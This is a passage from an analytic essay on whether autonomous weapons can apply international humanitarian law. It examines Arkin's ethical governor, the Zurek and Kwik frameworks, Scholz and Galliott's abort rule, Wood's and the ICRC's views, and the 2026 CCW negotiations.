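The second condition is stricter than IHL, which permits attacks on combatants but does not require them. A robot without a relevant order holds its fire, so a missing obligation protects people, while a missing prohibition endangers them. If the program uses negation as failure, it treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so the prohibition on attacking hospitals never applies to a hospital left off the map.

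Arkin's team graded military necessity from 1 to 5 and collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. The program decides whether harm is "excessive" by looking up the combination in a table of 20 invented values. At level 1 the governor accepts no harm to civilians, at level 2 it accepts low harm, at levels 3 and 4 medium, and at level 5 high. The program can apply the table easily, but somebody has to justify each value. Level 5 is the most troubling because "high" is the top category and has no upper limit.

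The governor also chooses the weapon. The prototype used made-up statistics, including these for an attack on a small convoy:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for release points that would destroy the target without violating a prohibition. It keeps the one that would cause the least harm. If that harm is within the limit in the table, the program stops searching; otherwise, it tries a less effective weapon. It therefore minimises harm across release points but not across weapons.

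This departs from the rule of precautions, which also covers the choice of weapon. It also fits awkwardly with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which Arkin's team cited as its guide. Walzer asks soldiers to actively try to reduce civilian harm, even at some risk to themselves. If their effects were independent, four Hellfires would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy, and each would have a danger radius one hundredth of the bomb's. A commander might still have good reasons to prefer the bomb, but the program never compares the two options if the bomb's harm is within the permitted limit.

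### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside an area where its orders allow attacks. There is a hospital west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The military necessity in the mission area is 2, so the governor may allow only low harm.

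The evidence module produces statements about the target and the surrounding buildings, and the governor tests them against its rules. No prohibition rules out every attack on the convoy, and the instruction to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack. The program then searches for a release point, rejecting one because the blast would damage the hospital and avoiding others that would damage the apartment building. It permits the attack from a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

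| What the program uses | Given or computed |
|---|---|
| The vehicles are an enemy convoy | Given by the simulated perception system |
| The building is a hospital, and the car is a taxi | Given by the scenario |
| Military necessity is 2, and low harm is acceptable | Given by the designers |
| The weapons' danger radii | Given by the designers |
| The convoy is inside the permitted area | Computed from positions |
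| A bomb at a certain point would damage the hospital | Computed from positions and radii |
| No prohibition holds, and an obligation does | Computed by logic |
| The release point with the least expected harm | Computed by search |

The program calculates distances and combines conditions, but people or other software supply every legal category. For example, it does not check whether the lorry drivers are soldiers or hired civilians, because the label "enemy convoy" settles that before the governor runs.

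In the other published scenario, enemy fighters gather for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because its designers classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The soldiers in Sharkey's example also let insurgents with a coffin pass, but for a different reason. The governor's rule would not protect mourners still on the road to the cemetery. It may also protect more than the law does, since the Protocol covers monuments and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage, and an ordinary cemetery may not qualify.

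### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's later position

Sharkey wrote in 2012 that the governor was only a back-end system that relied on information from systems others had yet to develop. On its own, he said, it could not tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. He was right about the prototype. Arkin's team called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of the research and had not yet decided how the governor would combine conflicting evidence.

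The two men disagreed about what the prototype was evidence for. Arkin hypothesized that robots might eventually observe the law better than human soldiers do, since a robot does not have to protect its own life and does not act out of anger or revenge. He did not claim that the prototype could identify a civilian. The simulation shows that a program can apply several legal prohibitions to a proposed attack and report which one blocked it. It doesn't test Arkin's hypothesis, because it doesn't compare the robot with human soldiers and it provides the correct labels in advance.

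Arkin later narrowed his intended use to limited missions, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, with the robots working beside soldiers. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons, rather than an immediate ban, while researchers studied whether such systems could reduce civilian casualties. He said he would not oppose a ban if they proved unable to do so. This position is closer to Sharkey's than their public debates suggest, although Sharkey wanted a ban without waiting for the research.

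### Building on the targeting cycle

A Dutch-based group took a commander's working procedure as its model instead of a robot's control system. In 2022 Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, proposed a hypothetical system that follows the targeting cycle used by NATO and the United States. The cycle has six stages:

1. Analyse the goals of the operation.
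2. Find and examine possible targets.
3. Compare the available weapons and methods.
4. Assign a weapon to a target.
5. Carry out the attack.
6. Assess the results.

The group then assigned legal tests to each stage. The second stage covers distinction and Article 57(3) of the Protocol, which requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The third covers proportionality, the duty to minimise harm and a check for illegal weapons. The attacker repeats the tests until the attack can no longer be called off, because civilians may have arrived since they were last applied.

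*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) divides the device's software into two parts. The first, called cognitive, lists possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians. This part may use learned models whose workings are hard to explain. The second part performs the legal tests with explicit formulas, so that an investigator can later see which tests an attack passed or failed. A commander can delegate one test to the software and perform the rest, but remains legally responsible for the attack.

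Since the results of an attack are uncertain, the system multiplies each score by its probability and adds the products. If an attack has a 70% chance of killing nobody, a 20% chance of killing two civilians and a 10% chance of killing ten, the expected number of deaths is 1.4. The later tests use this average, so they treat the attack like any other with the same expected harm, even one with no chance of killing ten civilians.

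The 2022 test for proportionality is short:

> proportionate(a) if expected harm / military advantage ≤ p

The number p marks the boundary between harm that is excessive and harm that is not. The group does not propose a value for it, and any value would be meaningless without a fixed scale for military advantage. If staff doubled every advantage score and left p unchanged, the program would accept twice as much civilian harm for the same targets. The people who label the training examples would therefore influence the legal standard even if they never saw p.

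### From legal words to formulas

The formulas also show how easily an encoder can change a rule without meaning to. The 2023 test for proportionality uses the civilians' welfare score, which falls as harm rises:

> proportionate(a) if military advantage ≤ p × civilian welfare

Suppose that the harm is 5, welfare is 1 divided by the harm, and p is 20, so that the right-hand side is 4. An attack with an advantage of 2 passes, while one with an advantage of 10 fails, although both do the same harm. This reverses the 2022 test. It is probably a misprint, because a greater advantage counts in favour of an attack in the same paper's formula for minimising harm. A program would still apply the formula as printed, even though a lawyer would understand what was meant.

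A smaller change affects Article 57(3), which covers choices between targets that offer a "similar" advantage. The 2022 formula uses the sign for "approximately equal", and the 2023 formula uses an ordinary equals sign. Replacing "similar" with "equal" makes the formula precise, but the rule then applies to almost no real choice. If two targets have advantage scores of 10.0 and 10.1, for example, the 2023 formula does not compare their danger to civilians.

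The order of the tests matters too. The 2023 framework runs them in parallel and keeps only attacks that pass them all. To pass the minimisation test, an attack must have the best combination of advantage and civilian welfare among all available options. Imagine that the commander requires an advantage of at least 10 and has two options:

| | Advantage | Harm | Advantage × welfare | Meets the commander's goal? |
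|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 5 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Attack B | 12 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Only A passes the minimisation test and only B meets the goal, so the system rejects both. IHL would not forbid B merely because a less useful attack was possible. The program would at least err by holding fire, and its designers could fix this by discarding attacks that do not meet the goal before comparing harm.

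These faults can all be fixed, and they were easy to find because the formulas were explicit. A neural network trained to output "lawful" or "unlawful" would have no written formula in which a reviewer could spot an inverted inequality.

The 2022 paper explains the principle of distinction but lists no module for it. The 2023 version adds one that removes attacks aimed at protected people or objects. Zurek and colleagues assume that the module's central function is "granted", although they say it would need sophisticated recognition in practice. They expect a program to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but regard identifying direct participation in hostilities as much harder. Their framework therefore leaves the definition as open as Arkin's governor does on the question that Sharkey considered most basic.

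Zurek and colleagues see their own unsolved problem in how to set the scores for harm and advantage. Commanders may disagree, for example, about whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. The group suggests that a commander could enter the scores, or that a program could learn them from examples labelled by people. They leave open whether the labellers' indirect influence amounts to human control.

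*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experimental verification of a system of this kind. An experiment can confirm that software performs its legal tests as written, but not that a score of 7 for capturing a hill is right.

*Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting model that compares harm with advantage for decision support. According to the Asser Institute (2023), a research centre for international law in The Hague, Taylor Woodcock found the next year that decision-support systems currently cannot make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. The two positions are compatible, since a formula may help a commander set out his reasoning even if it cannot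 supply the values in it.

### Encoding only the clear protections

Two Australian researchers, the defence scientist Jason Scholz and the military ethicist Jai Galliott, proposed a less ambitious program in work published from 2018. They contrast a "maximally-just" system, which would have to decide which attacks are acceptable, with a "minimally-just" one that only prevents some plainly unacceptable ones. A human chooses the target. The weapon then looks for signs of protection, such as a red cross or a clear gesture of surrender, and aborts if it finds one:

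> abort(a) if protected_emblem(a) or clear_surrender(a)

This rule does not need a definition of "civilian" and never authorises an attack. Its mistakes also have different consequences from those of a program that selects fighters. Suppose an army orders 1,000 strikes, five of which would mistakenly hit a marked hospital or ambulance. If a detector recognises 80% of emblems and falsely reports an emblem in 2% of the other strikes, it prevents four of the five mistakes and cancels about 20 strikes needlessly. The army can often carry out those 20 after a check. A needless cancellation may do more harm when the strike was meant to protect soldiers under fire.

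The emblem is only evidence of protection, and a hospital without one is still protected. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The organisation had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces, but the crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites. US investigators also said that the building had no internationally recognised emblem readily visible to the crew at night. A detector that looked for a red cross would probably have missed the hospital too. A weapon carrying an up-to-date list could have aborted the attack, so emblem detection works best if people also enter protected sites in advance.

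Enemies may misuse the red cross emblem. A member of the Colombian government's team wore one during the July 2008 rescue of hostages from the FARC guerrillas, as President Álvaro Uribe later admitted. A weapon programmed to spare anyone wearing the emblem would have spared him, which would still have been a good result, although he had no right to wear it. A fighter who paints a red cross on an ammunition lorry poses a harder problem, because the weapon would spare a vehicle that the other side may lawfully attack.

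The law forbids such tricks. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit loses its protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The enemy must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the unit ignores it. Under Scholz and Galliott's rule, the weapon does not have to evaluate "acts harmful to the enemy" as long as it always aborts. If commanders insist on an override for misused emblems, a person must make that judgement, and the protection depends on how readily commanders use the override.

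Signs of surrender are less standardised than the red cross emblem. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he does not commit a hostile act or try to escape. The requirement of clarity suits a program restricted to clear cases. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on the island of Failaka signalled their surrender to a drone launched from an American battleship. A program could reasonably learn to recognise people waving white cloths at a drone.

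Other cases are less clear. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, a British officer and two of his men died after going forward to accept what looked like an Argentine surrender. Soldiers nearby were still fighting, and the two sides seem to have misunderstood each other. A weapon that spared everyone in the area would also spare soldiers who had not surrendered. To spare only people with raised arms, it would need to tell individuals apart in a trench.

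In a third case, the men's gesture was easier to interpret than the law. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew of an Apache helicopter reported in February 2007 that two men near Baghdad wanted to surrender. A military lawyer replied that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Many lawyers reject that view. A program with the rule "abort if surrender is clear" would have aborted the attack unless its programmers had already included the lawyer's opinion as an exception.

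The proposal would therefore need to define success cautiously. If the weapon detects no emblem and no raised hands, an officer could take this as confirmation that the target is lawful, although the program has checked almost nothing about it. Such reassurance might have made the crew at Kunduz more confident in its mistake. A display that listed the signs the program had searched for would be safer than a green light.

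### Newer models and DARPA's benchmarks

Recent work relies more on numbers. *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* proposes two models based on Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities. One classifies an attack as proportional or disproportional, and the other assigns a degree of proportionality. Degrees fit a vague term better than a yes or a no, and a probability can express doubt about how many people are in a building. But a result of "60% proportional", like the classifier's score for the rebel unit's cook, could come from uncertain facts or from a disagreement about the law.

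Maathuis (2026), a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, criticises current tools for often treating proportionality as a fixed threshold or a simple linear trade-off, although the judgement changes with time and place. If an army cuts a town's electricity supply twice, the second attack may do more harm because the hospital has already used its reserve fuel. The criticism applies to Arkin's table, which has no entry for previous attacks. A more elaborate model could include earlier attacks, but somebody would have to choose more values for it.

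The US military's research agency, DARPA (2024), says its ASIMOV programme aims to develop benchmarks for the "ethical difficulty" of future uses of autonomous systems and for how ready the systems are for those uses. The agency had awarded seven contracts by December 2024, each for a different approach. Its call for proposals asks for a systematic breakdown of ethical values and ways to quantify them. These documents describe a plan and report no results, so they are not evidence that ethical difficulty or readiness can be measured in this way.

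A benchmark of this kind could help if it sorted missions by how much legal judgement they need. Attacking a warship in the open sea would score low, and searching houses for fighters would score high. Testers would need an agreed ranking of missions to check those scores, and experts might be more willing to agree on that ranking than on individual attacks.

The programs and proposals put the vague terms in these places:

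| Program or proposal | Vague term | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| British Nationality Act program | "Good character" | A human input, or an open condition in the answer |
| Arkin's governor | Combatant | Outside the governor, in the perception system, with a number as the threshold for certainty |
| Arkin's governor | Excessive harm | A stipulated table |
| Framework of Zurek and colleagues | Lawful target | Outside the framework, in a function it assumes |
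| Framework of Zurek and colleagues | Excessive harm | A number, p, and scores that people enter or label |
| Framework of Zurek and colleagues | "Similar" advantage | A stipulated rule of exact equality in the 2023 version |
| Scholz and Galliott's proposal | Civilian, excessive harm | Outside the system, with the human who chooses the target |
| Scholz and Galliott's proposal | Protected emblem, clear surrender | A stipulated list of signs |
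| Bayesian network models | Proportional | A number, as a probability or a degree |
| DARPA's ASIMOV programme | Ethical difficulty | A number, as a planned benchmark score |

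## Whether software has to apply the legal categories at all

Scholz and Galliott left the word "civilian" to the human who chooses the target, so their software never needed it, and perhaps no weapon's software does. Premise 2 of Sharkey's argument concerns a computer "that is to apply the rule of distinction", and he concludes that a computer cannot apply it. To conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful, one must also assume that the weapon's own software has to apply the rule. Several lawyers and philosophers reject this assumption. In their view, a commander applies "civilian" and "excessive" before the launch, and the weapon receives a narrower instruction that contains neither word.

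### Duties for people, instructions for weapons

In 2013 Michael Schmitt replied that Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* had confused whether a weapon is banned outright with whether a particular use of it is lawful. IHL bans a weapon outright if nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects. For other weapons, the law regulates each use. Schmitt argued that even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful where there are no civilians, such as against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from the shipping lanes. In *"Out of the Loop"*, also from 2013, he and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, added that people are involved in every autonomous system, because they set its parameters and decide to use it in a particular place.

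In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that IHL places duties on the people who fight and none on their equipment. When a soldier throws a hand grenade, for example, the soldier has to recognise civilians, not the grenade. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence, and Wood thinks that a machine cannot act in this sense because it only carries out a process that its user started. Article 57 of the Protocol supports the general point that the duties fall on people, since it imposes several of the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

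The reply divides the work between two rules:

> weapon: strike x if matches_profile(x) and inside_area(x) and before_deadline
>
> commander: activate the weapon if its strikes in that area, before that deadline, would be lawful

A target profile is the set of measurements that triggers a strike, such as the heat and shape of a tank. The vague legal terms come in only through the word "lawful", which appears in the commander's rule and not in the profile. The engineers who built today's autonomous weapons did not have to define "civilian". The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that armies generally use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present.

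Schmitt and Thurnher thought that armies might one day give a weapon conservative limits on civilian harm for each type of target, and that commanders could adjust them. That would put some of the judgement back into the code by setting a number for "excessive", as in Arkin's table.

### At sea, in the desert and in a town

Suppose a naval captain sends out a weapon to attack one class of submarine for two hours in a square of sea 20 kilometres across. The captain has already decided that enemy submarines are lawful targets, and the weapon only compares sonar signatures. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger such a weapon. The main danger is that several navies may have bought the same class of submarine, so the captain also has to establish that no neutral submarine of that class is in the area. The time limit has a precedent from 1907, when states agreed that an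 unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after those who laid it lose control of it.

In the desert, a commander can work out a time limit for the weapon's search. If enemy tanks are 20 kilometres from the nearest road, a lorry driving from the road across the sand at 40 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to reach them. If reconnaissance shows no civilians nearer than the road, a weapon that searches for hot, tank-sized objects for ten minutes will not meet a civilian lorry, but one that searches for an hour might. The BLU-108, which would pick out buses in a town, could be lawful here with no change to its software. The commander still depends on the reconnaissance, which may have missed a family of herders with a truck. The weapon would also fire at a tank whose crew had climbed out to surrender.

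Wood's hardest case is an enemy command centre in a town, with soldiers and between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, inside. He stipulates that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can use a precision-guided bomb or a small armed drone. The bomb would kill everyone inside and might harm people in the office building next door. The drone recognises uniforms well but weapons less well, so it will probably mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, and shoot three to five civilians. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful, and that choosing the bomb would be illegal because the rule of precautions requires the less harmful means.

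Wood's comparison of the death tolls is correct, but the civilians die for different reasons. The bomb is aimed at the building and kills the cleaners because they are inside. The drone's target profile describes people, and the drone fires at a cleaner because she matches it. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent, so the commander is the only attacker, and he directs either weapon at the command centre. But the commander has accepted an instruction that he expects will select people holding mops, in a building where he knows cleaners work. That seems to count as directing force at them.

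The case also includes only two weapons. If an operator could watch through the drone's camera and approve each shot, most of the cleaners would probably live. On the ICRC's reading, the rule of precautions may then require the commander to have an operator do this. Wood's conclusion is much better supported where thick walls block the radio link and no other method would work.

For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests a program that treats everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of direct participation. In many cases, he thinks, software could find that evidence by checking what a person does with a weapon:

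> participating(x) if armed(x) and aiming_at(x, friendly troops or protected people)

The program would ignore lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone. The army would miss some lawful targets as a result, but ignoring these people would endanger no civilians. The rule only has to give a sufficient condition for participation in hostilities, which is easier to write than a definition. It is still imperfect, because a shopkeeper who points a shotgun at soldiers looting his shop would meet the condition, even though he is defending himself and keeps his protection from attack.

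### Every possible strike

The ICRC agrees with Schmitt and Wood that the law binds people, but reaches a stricter conclusion. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore argues that when he activates the weapon, he must judge all possible strikes across the whole area and period, allowing for any changes he can reasonably foresee. On this view, each strike counts as an attack that began when he switched the weapon on. The ICRC states, in the executive summary it added to the paper in March 2026, that decisions about lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

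The difference from Wood's view matters when mistakes are rare but foreseeable. Suppose that a commander expects an anti-tank weapon to make 50 strikes, each with an independent 1% chance of hitting a tractor or a digger:

> expected number of civilian vehicles hit = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5
>
> chance of hitting at least one = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

Wood would weigh this risk against the value of the tanks and might accept it. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The ICRC cannot mean that every conceivable accident makes a weapon unlawful, since an ordinary shell can also go astray. Somebody therefore has to decide how likely a mistake must be before it is reasonable to expect it. The commander has to interpret the vague term instead of the program, but unlike the program can consult a lawyer.

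The ICRC thinks commanders can make this assessment only under tight limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would also restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only by use, and stops being one soon after the soldiers get out. A commander who activates a weapon at noon cannot know whether a bus it detects at two o'clock will be carrying soldiers.

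Proportionality is harder to judge in advance, because both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on which target the weapon finds. The ICRC allows an army to assess the advantage of some connected strikes together. For example, if an army sends several weapons against the radars of one air-defence system, it may value the destruction of each radar as part of the plan to disable the system. The commander has to justify each unconnected strike separately.

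People are the most difficult targets for software to classify. The ICRC points out that their protection can depend on the intent behind an act, and that even the white flag has no agreed meaning. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that an army may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors if it sends out swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness.

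Programmers who train a classifier on examples don't have to define "fighter", but the commander then gets a target profile that nobody can read. The ICRC thinks a weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it selects targets after activation. Wood replies that predictability is a matter of degree, so a less predictable weapon will have fewer lawful uses. A classifier that stays fixed after training is easier to defend, because testers can measure its errors in conditions like those of the mission.

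### Judgement at the moment of attack

The legal scholar Elliot Winter argued in 2020 that distinction requires judgement at the moment of attack. If he is right, a commander's careful assessment at launch is not enough for targets whose status can change, and the machine would need the ability Sharkey says it lacks.

The objection is strong for people, who can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds, but weak for submarines, which usually remain lawful targets for much longer than a two-hour mission. The problem also arises with weapons that are not autonomous, since an enemy may surrender while an artillery shell is in the air. But the shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas a loitering weapon may strike hours after launch, so its user has to predict much further ahead.

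Wood answers that whether someone violates the law depends on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman who enters a trench and can see that a man is bleeding and unarmed must spare him, but a pilot who attacks the same trench at high speed does not violate the law by failing to recognise what he cannot see. Article 41 of the Protocol protects a person who "should be recognized" as unable to fight, and Wood thinks that what a user should recognise depends on the weapon's distance and sensors. He is right about the pilot, but a commander who chooses a weapon also chooses how much he will be able to see. The commander is partly responsible for his ignorance if he could have sent a weapon with a camera and an operator.

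In a 2016 book chapter, "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare", the international law scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti made a different objection, that programming a weapon in advance binds an army's discretion too early, even if the weapon would satisfy every rule of IHL. They based it on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. An official who has discretion over licences must consider each application, so he may not decide in advance to refuse every one from a certain street. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that an army also exercises state power over the people it may kill, including enemy nationals, and that its duty to consider each case continues until it uses force.

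Their argument does not support premise 2, because they would still object if "civilian" were perfectly defined. It fits another of Sharkey's concerns much better. The soldiers who let insurgents pass with a coffin were using discretion that the law allowed them, and no instruction given beforehand would have made them let the insurgents pass.

The argument may rule out too many attacks. An officer who orders a bombardment for dawn decides about people he will never consider individually, and armies have done this for centuries without lawyers calling every such attack unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that the officer chooses a particular place and time and can cancel the order until the guns fire. That answer would also permit an autonomous weapon whose user limited it to a small area and a short period and could call it back. Administrative law developed for officials with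 files and offices, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to an army in combat. The duty seems most convincing when an army has singled out a particular person and has time to think about him.

### When the law starts to fit the sensors

Leaving the legal terms to commanders also carries a risk. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must turn his judgement into something a sensor can measure, and over time lawyers may treat the measurement as the law. A chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers, discusses this as the "objectivisation" of targeting law.

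The change could happen without anyone amending a treaty. Suppose an army first programs its weapons to attack only people who carry rifles inside a set area. This profile is an operational order, and officers still have to ask whether the people in the area are fighters. After a few years, the army's manual describes anyone who matches the profile as a fighter, and officers stop asking. A villager who carries a rifle to guard his goats has lost his protection, although Article 50 has not changed. In the disputed accounts of Lavender, officers treated a score in much the same way.

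Defenders of measurable criteria can point to greater consistency, since human experts disagree widely about proportionality. Lawyers could spend months examining a criterion before a war instead of minutes during it, and investigators could later check whether the weapon had followed it. An angry or frightened officer would also find it harder to reinterpret a fixed limit than a word such as "feasible".

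How far these gains justify the risk depends on whether the measurement is added to a commander's judgement or replaces it. If a commander must judge that a target is lawful and the weapon must also match the target to a profile, the profile can only rule out targets, so a crude one prevents some lawful attacks. If the profile replaces his judgement, a crude one can lead to the villager's death. The ICRC's own limits use criteria such as tanks, hours and square kilometres, which are easier to measure than "definite military advantage", but it wants commanders to apply them in addition to the existing rules.

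### What the negotiators wrote

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so a few states can prevent a decision. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking treaty negotiations that year.

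In 2023 the members asked a group of governmental experts to set out the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A few days later its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that IHL applies, and requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, according to the automatic and unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

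The description in paragraph 25 depends on who determines the target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the talks that the words "is capable of" govern the final version, so the purpose engineers designed a system for does not matter. He also explained that the phrase "specific group of targets", which limits the description, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system selects for itself does not count.

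If a commander in the desert picks out a formation of thirty tanks and sends a weapon against it, the weapon seems to fall outside the description, but it falls inside if he tells it to attack any tank of that type within 50 kilometres. To draw this distinction, the drafters had to say how much of the choice a human had made, but they did not have to define "civilian".

Earlier drafts of paragraph 36, which deals with human control, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair had asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. In the final week the wording became "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a third United Nations transcript.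 Italy understood the agreed text to cover control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey said for the record that the paragraph does not require constant direct control and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised. On these readings, a commander's judgement before launch can be enough, which is close to what Schmitt and Wood argue.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) commented on the July draft of the report, which would have prohibited the use of systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC supported this prohibition and proposed two additions. One would restrict the weapons' targets to military objectives by nature, a limit that had appeared in earlier drafts. The other would ban any system that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or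 contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words follow the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

The proposed ban avoids the problem of definition almost entirely. A programmer would not have to evaluate civilian(x) or participating(x), because the weapon could not select anyone as a target:

> permitted_profile(p) if not represents_person(p)

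Even Sharkey thought that sensors might be able to tell that something is a human being. The ban would not protect a civilian near a tank, so the commander would still have to judge proportionality. It would also forbid some attacks that IHL probably allows, such as one on uniformed soldiers in a trench far from any village. The ICRC accepts this because it doubts that realistic uses against people could avoid a significant risk of violations, and it fears that police forces and criminals would eventually acquire the weapons too.

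### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report of September did not end the disagreement about new law. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The main positions that month, as the United Nations and United Nations transcripts record them, were these:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
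|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| United States | The experts should first clarify how existing rules apply, under a mandate of several years |
| China | Supports developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that every member can accept |
| India | Wants further deliberation and no stigma on new technologies |
| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate with broad support |
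| France | Could support negotiations, but would accept a compromise |
| Austria, South Africa, Switzerland, Panama | Want negotiations on an instrument |
| Turkey | Opposes a binding instrument and does not accept that the report creates new duties |

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, reported that by August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, but the consensus rule meant this was not enough for a decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

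The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, in the words of Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief.

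Anews reports that the group of experts now has two years to do this and must also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Nakamitsu called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It repeated its call for a ban on systems that target people.

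Until the members agree on something else, commanders have to apply the existing law. How well they can do so depends partly on whether a system may change the parameters of its own mission, one of the questions that France listed as unfinished in September. A weapon that could enlarge its search area or extend its deadline would make strikes that its commander had never assessed.
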